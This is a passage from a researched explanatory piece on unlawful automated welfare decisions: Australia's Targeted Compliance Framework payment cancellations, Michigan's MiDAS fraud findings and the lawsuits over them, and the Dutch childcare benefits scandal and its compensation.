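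External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It kept cancelling payments until July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September, but concluded that it knew enough by March to do so. By continuing, it left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful. DEWR did not announce the pause when it began, and first briefed the Ombudsman in late November.

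In September 2024 DEWR paused a second kind of cancellation. When the system suspends someone's payment, they have four weeks to get back in touch, or "reconnect", before they lose it. The software had been counting the four weeks from the wrong notice, which shortened the period by about two days. After this pause, the system still cancelled 45 people's payments.

### The missing Digital Protections Framework

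The 2022 amendments also required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency, bias, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. Parliament set no deadline. DEWR drafted the rules and consulted on them in 2022 and 2023, then postponed them after the Royal Commission so that they would match the government's planned general rules for automated decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the secretary could have made the rules and revised them later. By August 2025, more than three years after the amendments, the secretary had still not made them.

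The draft would have required quality assurance for the design of automated processes and reasonable transparency for the people affected. DEWR said it already had many of these protections in practice. That was a weak reason for delay, because its existing checks had missed the unlawful cancellations for 17 months.

### What Deloitte found in the software

The government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to compare the software with DEWR's policy and business rules. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) could give no assurance that the framework reliably operated as the law and policy intended. Programmers had bypassed the original design with thousands of lines of duplicate and conflicting code, and DEWR had no complete map of how the parts fitted together. A repair for a fault that had affected 1,165 people introduced another fault, which wrongly penalised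 73 more.

Deloitte found no evidence that the software had ever included a way to exercise discretion. It also attributed two of the three published "IT defects" to the original design rather than to programming mistakes. The designers had mistranslated the policy, and the software did what they specified, so more testing against the same specification would not have revealed the errors.

Even so, Deloitte argued against suspending the whole framework. It counted 1,326 people harmed by the known defects over five years, in a system that handled about 640,000 cases a month. It calculated an error rate below 0.01% and compared this with rates of 5% to 6.5% in manual data processing.

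That comparison is misleading because nobody faced a cancellation in most of the roughly 38 million monthly cases (640,000 a month for five years). The figure of 1,326 also excludes the 964 people whose payments the agencies cancelled without exercising the discretion. Every cancellation for persistent failures between April 2022 and July 2024 was unlawful.

The review was also limited because it did not examine Services Australia's systems or human decision-making, as DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) notes. Deloitte's documents also contained errors, including case citations that a journalist questioned, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records a further corrected version of the final report in February 2026. The finding about discretion does not depend on those citations, because the Ombudsman reached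 the same conclusion from the agencies' own account of how they made decisions.

### Repaying people

Social security law limits how much back pay a person can get, and DEWR concluded that the law offered the 964 people no practical remedy. The department therefore used a separate government scheme for compensating defective administration. By December 1, 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445. That is roughly the four weeks of payment they had lost, so it included little or nothing for harms such as an eviction or a missed loan repayment.

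The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. People who wanted more had to retrieve old records to prove losses caused by the agencies' error. He recommended that DEWR consider all their losses and help them supply information before it decided. DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it.

The second report also found faults earlier in the process. Providers gave Services Australia too little information about job seekers' circumstances, and reviewers overturned a high proportion of providers' decisions. In the Penalty Zone, the system suspended payments automatically before people had a chance to explain, so they had to contest the penalty with no income. The Ombudsman suggested giving them five days to explain first.

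A larger round of compensation began in October 2026. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* covers reconnection cancellations from December 2020 to the end of 2025, and cancellations for refusing or losing a job from April 2022. DEWR is inviting the people it thinks most likely to qualify, but they must apply, and an invitation does not guarantee payment. A written statement will usually be enough to claim the lost benefit and up to A$250 in other losses, but larger claims need evidence.

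These rules require less paperwork than those the Ombudsman had criticised, but claimants still have to act first, even though the agencies know whose payments they cancelled and when. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR explained that it looks at cases individually because some people had found work or had too much income to qualify, so the cancellation may have cost them nothing.

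The number of people involved is disputed. Economic Justice Australia, a network of community legal centres, estimates that roughly 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally, and its chief executive repeats the figure in the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026). The statement also reports more than 80,000 cancellations in one year under the rules that have now resumed, so the estimate is plausible if the counting error affected nearly every cancellation. Correct counting would have let far fewer people keep their payments, because the extra two days would have helped only those who used them to reconnect.

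### The penalties return

On October 26, 2026, DEWR resumed reconnection cancellations and suspensions for refusing suitable work, but not the cancellations for persistent failures that had affected the 964 people. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's secretary, Duggan (2026), explained that where the law calls for discretion, penalties will stay paused until human decision-making is in place, which he expected in the first quarter of 2027. In December 2025, the government announced A$44 million for this and other repairs (The Point, 2026).

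Duggan argued that the other penalties should resume because Parliament had enacted them and the department had a duty to administer them lawfully. He made the restart conditional on successful testing, changes to the software and better guidance for decision makers.

Five organisations on DEWR's advisory group, including the Australian Council of Social Service, opposed the restart. They said in a joint statement that the department had not adequately shown how it had fixed the unlawful decision-making. They also objected that people routinely waited more than three hours on the phone for help with unfair penalties. The Council's chief executive, Cassandra Goldie, said that the Digital Protections Framework was still missing. The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) adds that the system can again cancel payments without human oversight, and that the employment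 minister, Amanda Rishworth, had called the system's legality "a matter for the secretary".

DEWR's distinction is reasonable but limited. Test results could show that the software now counts four weeks correctly, but correct counting would not help a woman who spent the last of those weeks in hospital, or on hold to the helpline. She needs someone to hear her reason before the payment ends. The critics also have grounds to ask for proof, because 45 cancellations followed the 2024 pause even though DEWR said at the time that it had stopped them.

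### Proposals for general rules

DEWR consulted on a draft of the Digital Protections Framework in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October. The draft covers all the national government's employment programs, but no other benefits. The Attorney-General's Department has been working on broader rules for automated decisions since the Royal Commission recommended reform. The Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill is a separate proposal, but it is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without the government's support.

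The Ombudsman's non-binding guidance advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating a discretion, and to test a system against the legislation itself whenever they modify it. DEWR did not modify its software in 2022, so testing only after software changes would have missed the problem. Agencies also need to test their systems when the law changes.

A related dispute concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Amendments in 2024 provided for a standard assessment of each person's needs, from which the scheme's agency would calculate a budget by a set method. Critics fear that neither officials nor the tribunal will be able to depart from the result when the assessment tool misses something important. If they are right, the formula could give a disabled man too few hours of care even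 though the assessor recorded every answer correctly, and nobody would have the power to add more.

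## MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013, almost two years before Robodebt, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The software averaged people's wages and billed them for supposed overpayments. Until the agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, MiDAS could also issue a finding that someone had lied on purpose and add a penalty of up to four times the benefit, often before any employee had looked at the case.

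The state was short of money when it commissioned the system. Carr writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession. State auditors had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

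### From a discrepancy to a fraud finding

Two opinions from the same federal case give the fullest account of the procedure. The first is Judge David Lawson's December 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The second is Judge Alice Batchelder's partial dissent from the Sixth Circuit's 2023 ruling on appeal, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*.

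A case usually began when a former employer disputed a claim, or when data matching found a discrepancy between someone's benefits and the wages employers had reported. Like Robodebt, MiDAS averaged income, spreading a quarter's wages over 13 weeks. The agency told Khadija Cole, for example, that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in the spring of 2014. It demanded that she repay all 13 payments of $362, a total of $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824.

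MiDAS next sent the person a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud" or explain what she had supposedly done. One question was whether she had intentionally given false information, and the program ignored a "No". The other was why she believed she had been entitled to benefits, and coded rules that the agency called logic trees determined the result from her answer.

| Reply to the questionnaire | Result |
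|---|---|
| She had not yet been paid when she reported, gave net instead of gross pay, did not understand how to report, or thought her employer reported for her | Overpayment by mistake |
| She needed the money, or someone else had reported or filed the claim for her | Fraud |
| "Other" | No automatic finding |
| No reply within 10 or 14 days | Fraud |

The form had no box for people who thought they had qualified for benefits. A blind man whose daughter filed his weekly reports would truthfully tick that someone else had reported for him, and the program would then determine that he had committed fraud. People could add a statement and evidence, but according to Batchelder, MiDAS ignored these unless the person had also ticked "Other".

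The US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programs, found that most of the automatic fraud determinations came from unanswered questionnaires. Like Robodebt, MiDAS treated a failure to reply as proof of a debt, but it also took this as proof that the person had meant to deceive. As Lawson noted, MiDAS had no way to assess intent.

Many people had no reason to expect a questionnaire, because the agency also ran MiDAS on claims up to six years old, dating back to the recession. A state lawyer confirmed this at a hearing reported in the Detroit Free Press's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* (2017). Some recipients had been back at work for years. Those who had once chosen electronic contact got a generic email telling them to check an online account they no longer used. Everyone else's questionnaire went to the last address in the program's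 database. Thousands of letters came back as undeliverable, and the agency did not follow them up.

Michelle Davison gave the agency her new address in December 2014, after a letter to her old one came back. The agency sent its fraud finding to the new address but never resent the questionnaire. She said she first learned of the finding when the tax authorities intercepted her refund. Patti Jo Cahoo's case is less clear because she admitted that she had deleted the agency's emails and left its online letters unread. She stopped receiving benefits in June 2013 and discovered the full debt on her credit report while considering bankruptcy.

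The finding came in three letters, two of them with the same title and form number. One explained the supposed overpayment, another accused the person of deliberately misleading the agency without saying why it thought so, and the third contained the bill. The penalty was twice the overpayment if the overpayment was under $500, and four times the overpayment otherwise. Stephen Geskey, a senior agency official, said this was the highest penalty in the country and that most states charged 10% to 15%.

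The person had 30 days to appeal, and the letters did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. If she missed the deadline and did not pay, MiDAS intercepted her tax refunds, and the agency garnished her wages if the refunds did not cover the debt. Interest ran at 1% a month.

### What the 93% error rate covers

Many accounts of MiDAS state that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. The figure comes from an agency review of 22,427 findings, completed in late 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of those were not fraud. The computer alone had made the 22,427 findings, according to the Associated Press (2017), and the state was still reviewing 28,000 others.

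In August 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished reviewing all the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for cases the computer decided alone and those it opened and then referred to an investigator.

| Findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
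| Computer alone, full review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, full review | 22,589 | 44% |
| All findings in the full review | 62,784 | 70% |

The best available estimate of the error rate for fully automated fraud findings is therefore 85%. If the first 22,427 cases are all among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest, so the early group had a higher error rate than fully automated findings overall. The table leaves out another 4,955 cases that had already ended on appeal.

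A reversal cancelled the fraud finding but not necessarily the debt. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. This claim is hard to reconcile with the agency's own earlier figures. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, and the agency had reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, it had originally averaged wages over a quarter, which cannot show that someone was overpaid in a particular week. It upheld such cases only if the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have cheated, but the agency had no evidence of it.

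The gap between 85% and 44% does not establish that human review halved the error rate, because the two groups probably contained different kinds of cases. People who ticked "Other", for example, avoided an automatic finding, so investigators may have seen more cases where the claimant had given an explanation. The figures also leave out everyone who had appealed, and people may have been more likely to appeal the weakest findings in one group than in the other.

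The agency's version of human involvement was a poor safeguard, since 44% of the findings involving employees were still wrong. Lawson's opinion suggests this was because employees who made fraud findings applied the same logic trees as the computer, so an unanswered questionnaire led to the same result whether an employee or the computer handled it. In Davison's file, employees' names appear beside nearly every step.

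### How the errors came to light

Claimants and their lawyers found the problem through individual appeals. Carr writes that when people challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence. Government Technology describes Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had truthfully reported that he quit his job. At his hearing, a representative confirmed that the agency had his report and conceded that he had committed no fraud.

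Few people could prepare properly for such a hearing because, according to Batchelder, claimants could not see the agency's information and arrived without knowing what they had to disprove. The agency began sending the judges its reasons privately, and when some judges expressed concern, it removed them from fraud appeals.

In April 2015 a group of claimants and the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit legal organisation, sued in federal court. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings that August. Its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, said employees had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. Batchelder pointed to another possible reason, which the agency denied: the Department of Labor had just learned of the practice and warned that it was illegal.

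In a second opinion, from 2021 and also called *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, Lawson quotes the department as writing in September 2015 that every fraud finding first required a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations, and that "the determination may not be made by an automated system". Moffett-Massey replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. In November the department formally reported that the agency's practices violated federal law. Geskey testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees for fraud and that the agency had not listened.

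The state auditor published two reports in 2016. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) covers the first, which found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed. The other 92% include findings that the judges modified or sent back to the agency, so the people involved were not necessarily all innocent. Judges also upheld only 21% of the agency's appealed decisions that did not involve fraud. The backlog of appeals had passed 26,000 in April 2015.

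FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the second audit found the agency needed to explain its accusations better and gather more information before finding fraud. Batchelder adds that auditors found the agency had failed to answer more than 90% of calls to the number printed on its fraud letters.

Switching off the function had left the existing findings in force. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from the Detroit area, wrote to the governor in spring 2016 and insisted on a review. When the first results came out in December, FOX 17 (2016) reported that the agency was refunding $5.4 million to 2,571 people. The state reassigned Moffett-Massey a few weeks later (Associated Press, 2017).

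The agency's fund for penalties and interest had meanwhile grown from $3.1 million in 2011 to about $160 million. In January 2017 Governor Rick Snyder took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The same day, he signed the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016), which bars the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer identified a discrepancy. An employee must first examine the facts and independently decide that the person acted intentionally. The law also forbids using averaged quarterly wages to reduce benefits, but it kept the fourfold penalty.

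MiDAS stayed in use for other work. In December 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was still planning to replace it (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023).

### The 2017 federal settlement

The Sugar Law Center's case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in a settlement in early 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to suspend collection under the automated findings and to review them. According to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), it would also send fraud findings by post as well as email, obtain wage records it could attribute to particular weeks, and delay collection while an appeal was pending.

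The agency said it had already adopted many of these practices in 2015, but the settlement made them binding. The announced terms included no compensation, which other claimants sought in two further lawsuits.

### Cahoo: officials and contractors

Cahoo and four others sued in March 2017, seeking damages from 19 agency employees and three contractors, not from the agency itself. American officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right already clearly established in law.

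In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit refused the officials immunity at an early stage, when it had to assume the allegations were true. The court later summarised its ruling as holding that the plaintiffs had a clearly established right to notice and a hearing before the state cut off benefits, garnished wages or seized tax refunds. The officials were bound by that rule even though a computer had made the decision.

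Lawson then refused to let the case proceed as a class action, because some people had received the notices and others had not. In 2021 he ruled that the questionnaires did not adequately tell people that the agency suspected them of fraud, but he left it to a jury to decide how this had affected each plaintiff. He dismissed one plaintiff's claim and the claims against all the remaining officials except Moffett-Massey and Geskey.

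In 2023 the Sixth Circuit voted two to one to give those two immunity as well. The evidence showed that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost current benefits. The agency had accused them over benefits they had already received, and it took money only months or years after sending notices that offered an appeal. *Goldberg v. Kelly* and similar cases concerned ongoing payments that an agency cut off, and the majority knew of no precedent that clearly condemned Michigan's forms in this situation. It did not decide whether the forms were constitutional, but it wrote that it made no sense to let a computer make findings about intent or to use averaging.

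Batchelder argued that the injury occurred when the agency declared someone guilty, so the person needed proper notice and a hearing first. Oddly, under the majority's approach, the same search through old claims that made people less likely to see the notices also put their cases outside the clearest precedents.

The claims against the contractors lasted longer. FAST Enterprises had configured the software and built its letter templates, while CSG Government Solutions had advised the agency and managed the project. Both said that the agency alone had set the rules. Lawson accepted that the agency controlled the logic trees, but he held that FAST could not avoid the lawsuit by saying it had followed instructions, because there were many reasons to question those instructions.

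CSG's responsibility was harder to decide. The company had recommended averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant gave usable information, and had urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. But it had also proposed a clearer questionnaire and wanted an examiner to review the system's recommended decisions. The agency adopted averaging but not these safeguards. Lawson thought advice alone might not make CSG responsible, but the company had also supervised the project and monitored the system's performance.

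He first decided that the plaintiffs' injuries were "fairly traceable" to both companies, a low threshold for being allowed to sue. In 2021 he found enough evidence of causation for a jury to consider. The case never reached a jury because the four plaintiffs settled with the companies for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Both companies maintained that they would have won. The case shows that a contractor can face trial for its part in such a system, but leaves open whether either company was liable.

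### Bauserman: damages from the state

Grant Bauserman, Karl Williams and Teddy Broe sued the agency in a Michigan court in 2015, claiming that it had violated their right to due process under the state constitution. The first issue was whether they had met the deadline. People suing the state had six months to file a claim or give notice of one, and the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* describes two possible starting points for that period, the notice of disqualification and the seizure of property. If the period began with the notice, someone who learned of the accusation only when her refund was seized might already have been too late to sue.

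The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the filing deadline ran from the first seizure. Bauserman and Broe had filed in time but Williams had not, according to a later Michigan Court of Appeals opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*.

The agency then argued that the plaintiffs had no valid claim for damages under the state constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). It held that people can claim money from the state for a violation of their constitutional rights unless the constitution has given another branch of government the job of enforcing the right, or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* quotes both exceptions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022),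 the court had never before held that such damages were available. The ruling allowed the claim to proceed but did not decide whether MiDAS had violated anyone's rights.

The state settled for $20 million three months later, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*. A court approved the settlement in January 2024. Carr puts the class at about 3,000 people, so the settlement averages roughly $6,700 per person before legal fees.

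The 2019 ruling limited the class to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015. MiDAS had been running for 17 months by then. Kristen Mendyk, one of the *Cahoo* plaintiffs, had her tax refunds seized and her wages garnished from May 2014, so she fell outside the class. The settlement also excluded people who had paid nothing but whose credit or job prospects had suffered because of the accusation.

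The agency's full review covered findings against 49,910 people, about 17 times the number in the class. Not everyone outside the class had a claim, since the agency upheld some findings and never collected anything on many of those it reversed. The review led to $20.8 million in refunds, but the refunds did not compensate anyone for a bankruptcy or a lost home. In early 2017 the agency said it had not yet repaid some people because it did not have accurate contact information for them.

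## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority reimburses working and studying parents for part of their childcare costs. Between 2012 and 2018 it wrongly labelled an estimated 26,000 of them as fraudsters, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023). Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some were evicted because they could no longer pay their rent.

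The harm in the Dutch scandal had three separate causes. The authority used a machine-learned risk score to choose applications for checking, fraud investigators stopped payments to whole groups of parents, and under an all-or-nothing reading of the law, the authority reclaimed a full year's benefit over a small error. Many accounts nevertheless focus on the software, which included machine learning, unlike Robodebt and MiDAS. Blokker (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal*, calls the use of algorithms "a core dimension of the entire policy".

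### How a small error cost a year's benefit

The authority pays the benefit in advance and works out the final amount afterwards, so even careful parents may have to repay some of it. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the state reimburses up to 96% of childcare costs for a low-income household and 33.3% for a high-income one. Parents must pay the rest. If they paid this contribution late or incompletely, or if a signature was missing from the childcare contract, the authority could take back everything it had paid and stop all future payments.

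Suppose two mothers each have a childcare bill of €12,000 for the year, and each ends up €100 short on her own contribution.

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Share reimbursed | 96% | 33.3% |
| Benefit paid in advance | €11,520 | €3,996 |
| Mother's own contribution | €480 | €8,004 |
| Amount she failed to pay | €100 | €100 |
| Repayment if the benefit follows the €11,900 actually paid | €96 | €33 |
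| Repayment under all-or-nothing | €11,520 | €3,996 |

The strict reading multiplies each debt by 120. The poorer mother also owes almost three times as much as the richer one for the same mistake, because she had received more in benefits.

She might also have to repay the full amount at once. Officials could label a parent a fraudster however minor the error. As Amnesty International describes, a parent with that label who had received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000, automatically got a second label for "deliberate intent or gross negligence". Nobody verified the second label, which barred the parent from paying in instalments. The authority used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. The size of a debt is not evidence of intent, particularly when the all-or-nothing rule has inflated it from €96.

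The average amount reclaimed was €27,500 to €30,000, according to a case summary from the University of Antwerp. That is about two and a half years of benefit for the poorer mother.

### Investigations of whole groups

In 2013 the Dutch press reported that organised criminals had claimed benefits for Bulgarians who were not entitled to them. The reports added to the pressure on the government, which was already tightening enforcement. The tax authority also had to show that it was recovering enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new fraud detection. This requirement rewarded officials for reclaiming money whether or not the accusation was right.

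Investigators often began with a childcare provider or a community and then treated everyone connected with it as a suspect. After one alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, the authority investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials searched the database by nationality, received the names in a spreadsheet and looked for signs that the group was "homogeneous", such as family ties or a shared background. They took homogeneity as a possible sign of organised abuse. Amnesty International also reports that officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

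In Eindhoven, investigators suspected a childminding agency, and the authority stopped the benefits of parents who used it. The authority did not need a risk score to do this. Officials chose to judge the parents as a group, using names supplied by a computer.

The compensation agency that the government later set up uses five criteria to recognise this kind of treatment, which the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, sets out:

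- the authority stopped the benefit without assessing the parent individually;
- it demanded too broad a range of documents;
- it ran a "zero tolerance" investigation;
- it found something missing and did not ask for it;
- it refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

### The risk classification model

The authority adopted its risk classification model in 2013. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the privacy regulator, on which Amnesty International's account relies. The model worked as follows:

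1. Developers compared past applications that the authority had classed as correct with those it had classed as incorrect, and derived several dozen risk factors.
2. A new application or renewal earned points for each factor it met, according to the factor's weight. The total was its risk score.
3. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically.
4. The highest-scoring ones went to an official for manual review. The official did not see why the model had scored them highly.
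5. The model was self-learning, which means it could adjust how it scored applications as new results came in, without a programmer writing the change.

One input to the model was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The University of Antwerp describes a "twin test" in which the regulator compared two invented applicants who were identical except that one was Dutch. The model gave the non-Dutch applicant a higher risk score. This makes it hard to accept the government's statement to Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor.

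Blokker lists the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre as another input. But he also presents the model as an application of SyRI, which was a separate system.

The model's training data could have introduced bias even without the citizenship question. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents each submit one application, and 100 applications in each group are faulty. Officials suspect foreigners, so they check 500 of the non-Dutch applications and only 100 of the Dutch ones. They find 50 faulty non-Dutch applications and 10 faulty Dutch ones. If the developers count every unchecked application as correct, non-Dutch parents appear to make five times as many errors, and the next version of the model sends even more of their applications for checking. Researchers at the University of Antwerp argue that something like this happened, as the results of investigations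 aimed at foreigners fed back into the model.

Its summary also states that the authority cut off people the model flagged, with no human assessment afterwards. Amnesty International says that payments stopped when the model selected someone, and that an official then reviewed the file. Amnesty's account is better supported because it follows the regulator's investigation. In both accounts, the parent lost her income before anyone had looked at her case. Any official who then reviewed it had only a high score to go on, and could not easily decide that the model was mistaken without knowing the reasons for the score.

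### Did the model matter less than the law?

Much of the harm arguably did not depend on the model. The authority used it to choose whom to check, not to set the size of the debt. If the authority had picked applications by lottery, the poorer mother would still have owed €11,520 once an official found the missing €100. If it had kept the model but recovered debts in proportion, she would have owed €96. The group investigations did not depend on the model either, and the authority was demanding full repayment years before 2013, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims*. Amnesty International, whose report is about the model, calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to it.

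Using a model that sends more foreigners for checking is discrimination even if every debt is calculated correctly, because more foreigners then lose their payments during the investigation, including those who turn out to have done nothing wrong.

When the penalty for an error is ruinous, a model that is better at finding errors does more damage. Suppose officials can check 1,000 files a month. If a random selection contains 50 files with some small fault and the model's selection contains 300, using the model ruins six times as many families under the same law. According to the University of Antwerp, the software that searched parents' documents for mistakes, such as a wrongly filled box, was extremely accurate, and this accuracy produced many of the victims.

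The law and the enforcement policy therefore mostly explain why the harm was so severe, while the model helps explain who was harmed and perhaps how many. Nobody can divide the victims neatly between these causes. The compensation agency's five criteria concern how the authority treated parents, not how it selected them, so its count of victims cannot be used to work out how many the model had flagged.

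### Why appeals failed

A parent could file an objection with the tax authority, then go to a district court, and then appeal to the Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the government. For years these routes helped almost no one who faced the all-or-nothing rule.

Many parents had to prove they were entitled to the benefit without knowing what was in dispute. The authority asked them for more evidence but consistently refused to explain which document was missing or which fact was wrong. A father might send a year of bank statements when the problem was an unsigned contract.

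The courts did not always see the full file either. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for many of the parents, said in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* that in her clients' experience the authority "broke the law by withholding documents". If the authority leaves a parent's reply out of the file, a judge may conclude that she failed to answer a reasonable question.

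Even a parent with a complete file was subject to the Council of State's reading of the law. Under that reading, a parent who could not show that she had paid all her childcare costs was entitled to nothing for that year. A €96 discrepancy therefore led to a debt of €11,520. The Council also read article 26 of the act on income-related benefits as making her liable for the whole of any overpayment, so the authority could not reduce the debt on grounds of hardship.

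The law did not clearly require this. According to DutchNews.nl, Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration at the University of Groningen, argued that the authority was not legally required to reclaim €10,000 when a parent could not justify €10, and that the courts did not have to approve it. On October 23, 2019, the Council of State abandoned both parts of its earlier reading, ruling that the authority could base the benefit on the costs a parent had actually paid and could weigh her circumstances before recovering the money.

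Robodebt's victims often won before a tribunal whose rulings did not bind the department. In the Dutch scandal, the court that could have corrected the method for all parents endorsed it. Each judgment upholding it gave the authority another reason to continue and lower courts less room to disagree.

In November 2021 the Council of State published a study of its own conduct and apologised. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who chaired its administrative law division, said it had taken a strict line for too long and should have given parents better legal protection. Aleid Wolfsen, the head of the privacy regulator, accused the court of taking part in discrimination because it had apparently failed to notice that so many of the parents had dual nationality.

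Wolfsen's charge is harder to support than the one the court admitted. Judges deciding one appeal at a time had no access to the risk scores and could not see how the authority had selected people, although a pattern in the appeals might have made them ask. But they could see in every such file that the debt was out of proportion to the error.

### How the scandal came to light

González Pérez represented parents affected by the Eindhoven investigation. By comparing their cases, she could see that the authority had treated them as a group, which no parent could have learned from their own letter.

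The National Ombudsman investigated the same affair. In August 2017 he reported that the authority had been disproportionately harsh towards 232 families, and he recommended compensating them. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the authority, had advised internally that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. In 2016 and 2017 four advisory bodies, including the Court of Audit, also warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt.

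The case became a national scandal after journalists, chiefly Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, began covering it in 2018. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents and answers from ministers, even though Omtzigt belonged to a governing party.

The workings of the risk model became public only in July 2020, when the privacy regulator described them. This was about three years after the Ombudsman's report and nine months after the Council of State had changed its reading of the law. Parents could see that their payments had stopped and that the debt was absurd, but they had no way of seeing a risk score.

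### Resignation, fines and a second inquiry

A parliamentary committee published its report on the scandal, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on January 15, 2021. The cabinet admitted that the authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawfully keeping and using data on nationality, both in the risk model and in its searches for organised fraud. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The fines established that the data processing was illegal, but the money did not go to the parents, and the fines were a weak deterrent because one part of the state was paying another.

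A wider parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy followed. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), held the government, parliament and the courts responsible and warned that a similar scandal could happen again. Bouwmeester had similarly argued in 2023 that weak control by parliament and the courts helps to explain why the policy began and why it lasted. Parliament shared the blame with the executive because it had passed the law and called for tougher action against fraud.

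### Compensation in 2026

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent. By the end of 2025, the compensation agency had recognised 43,753 of 69,577 applicants as victims and had paid at least €30,000 to 43,301 of those victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The average award was €40,418. The total had passed €1.7 billion, according to answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament. By comparison, the University of Antwerp puts the losses from the Bulgarian fraud at about €10 million.

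The agency awards 25% of the amount a parent wrongly lost, plus €500 for every half-year that her problems lasted. If the poorer mother's problems lasted six years, she would be awarded €2,880 plus €6,000. Returning the €11,520 she lost would bring the total to €20,400, which is below the €30,000 minimum, so she would get €30,000. About 60% of recognised parents received the minimum.

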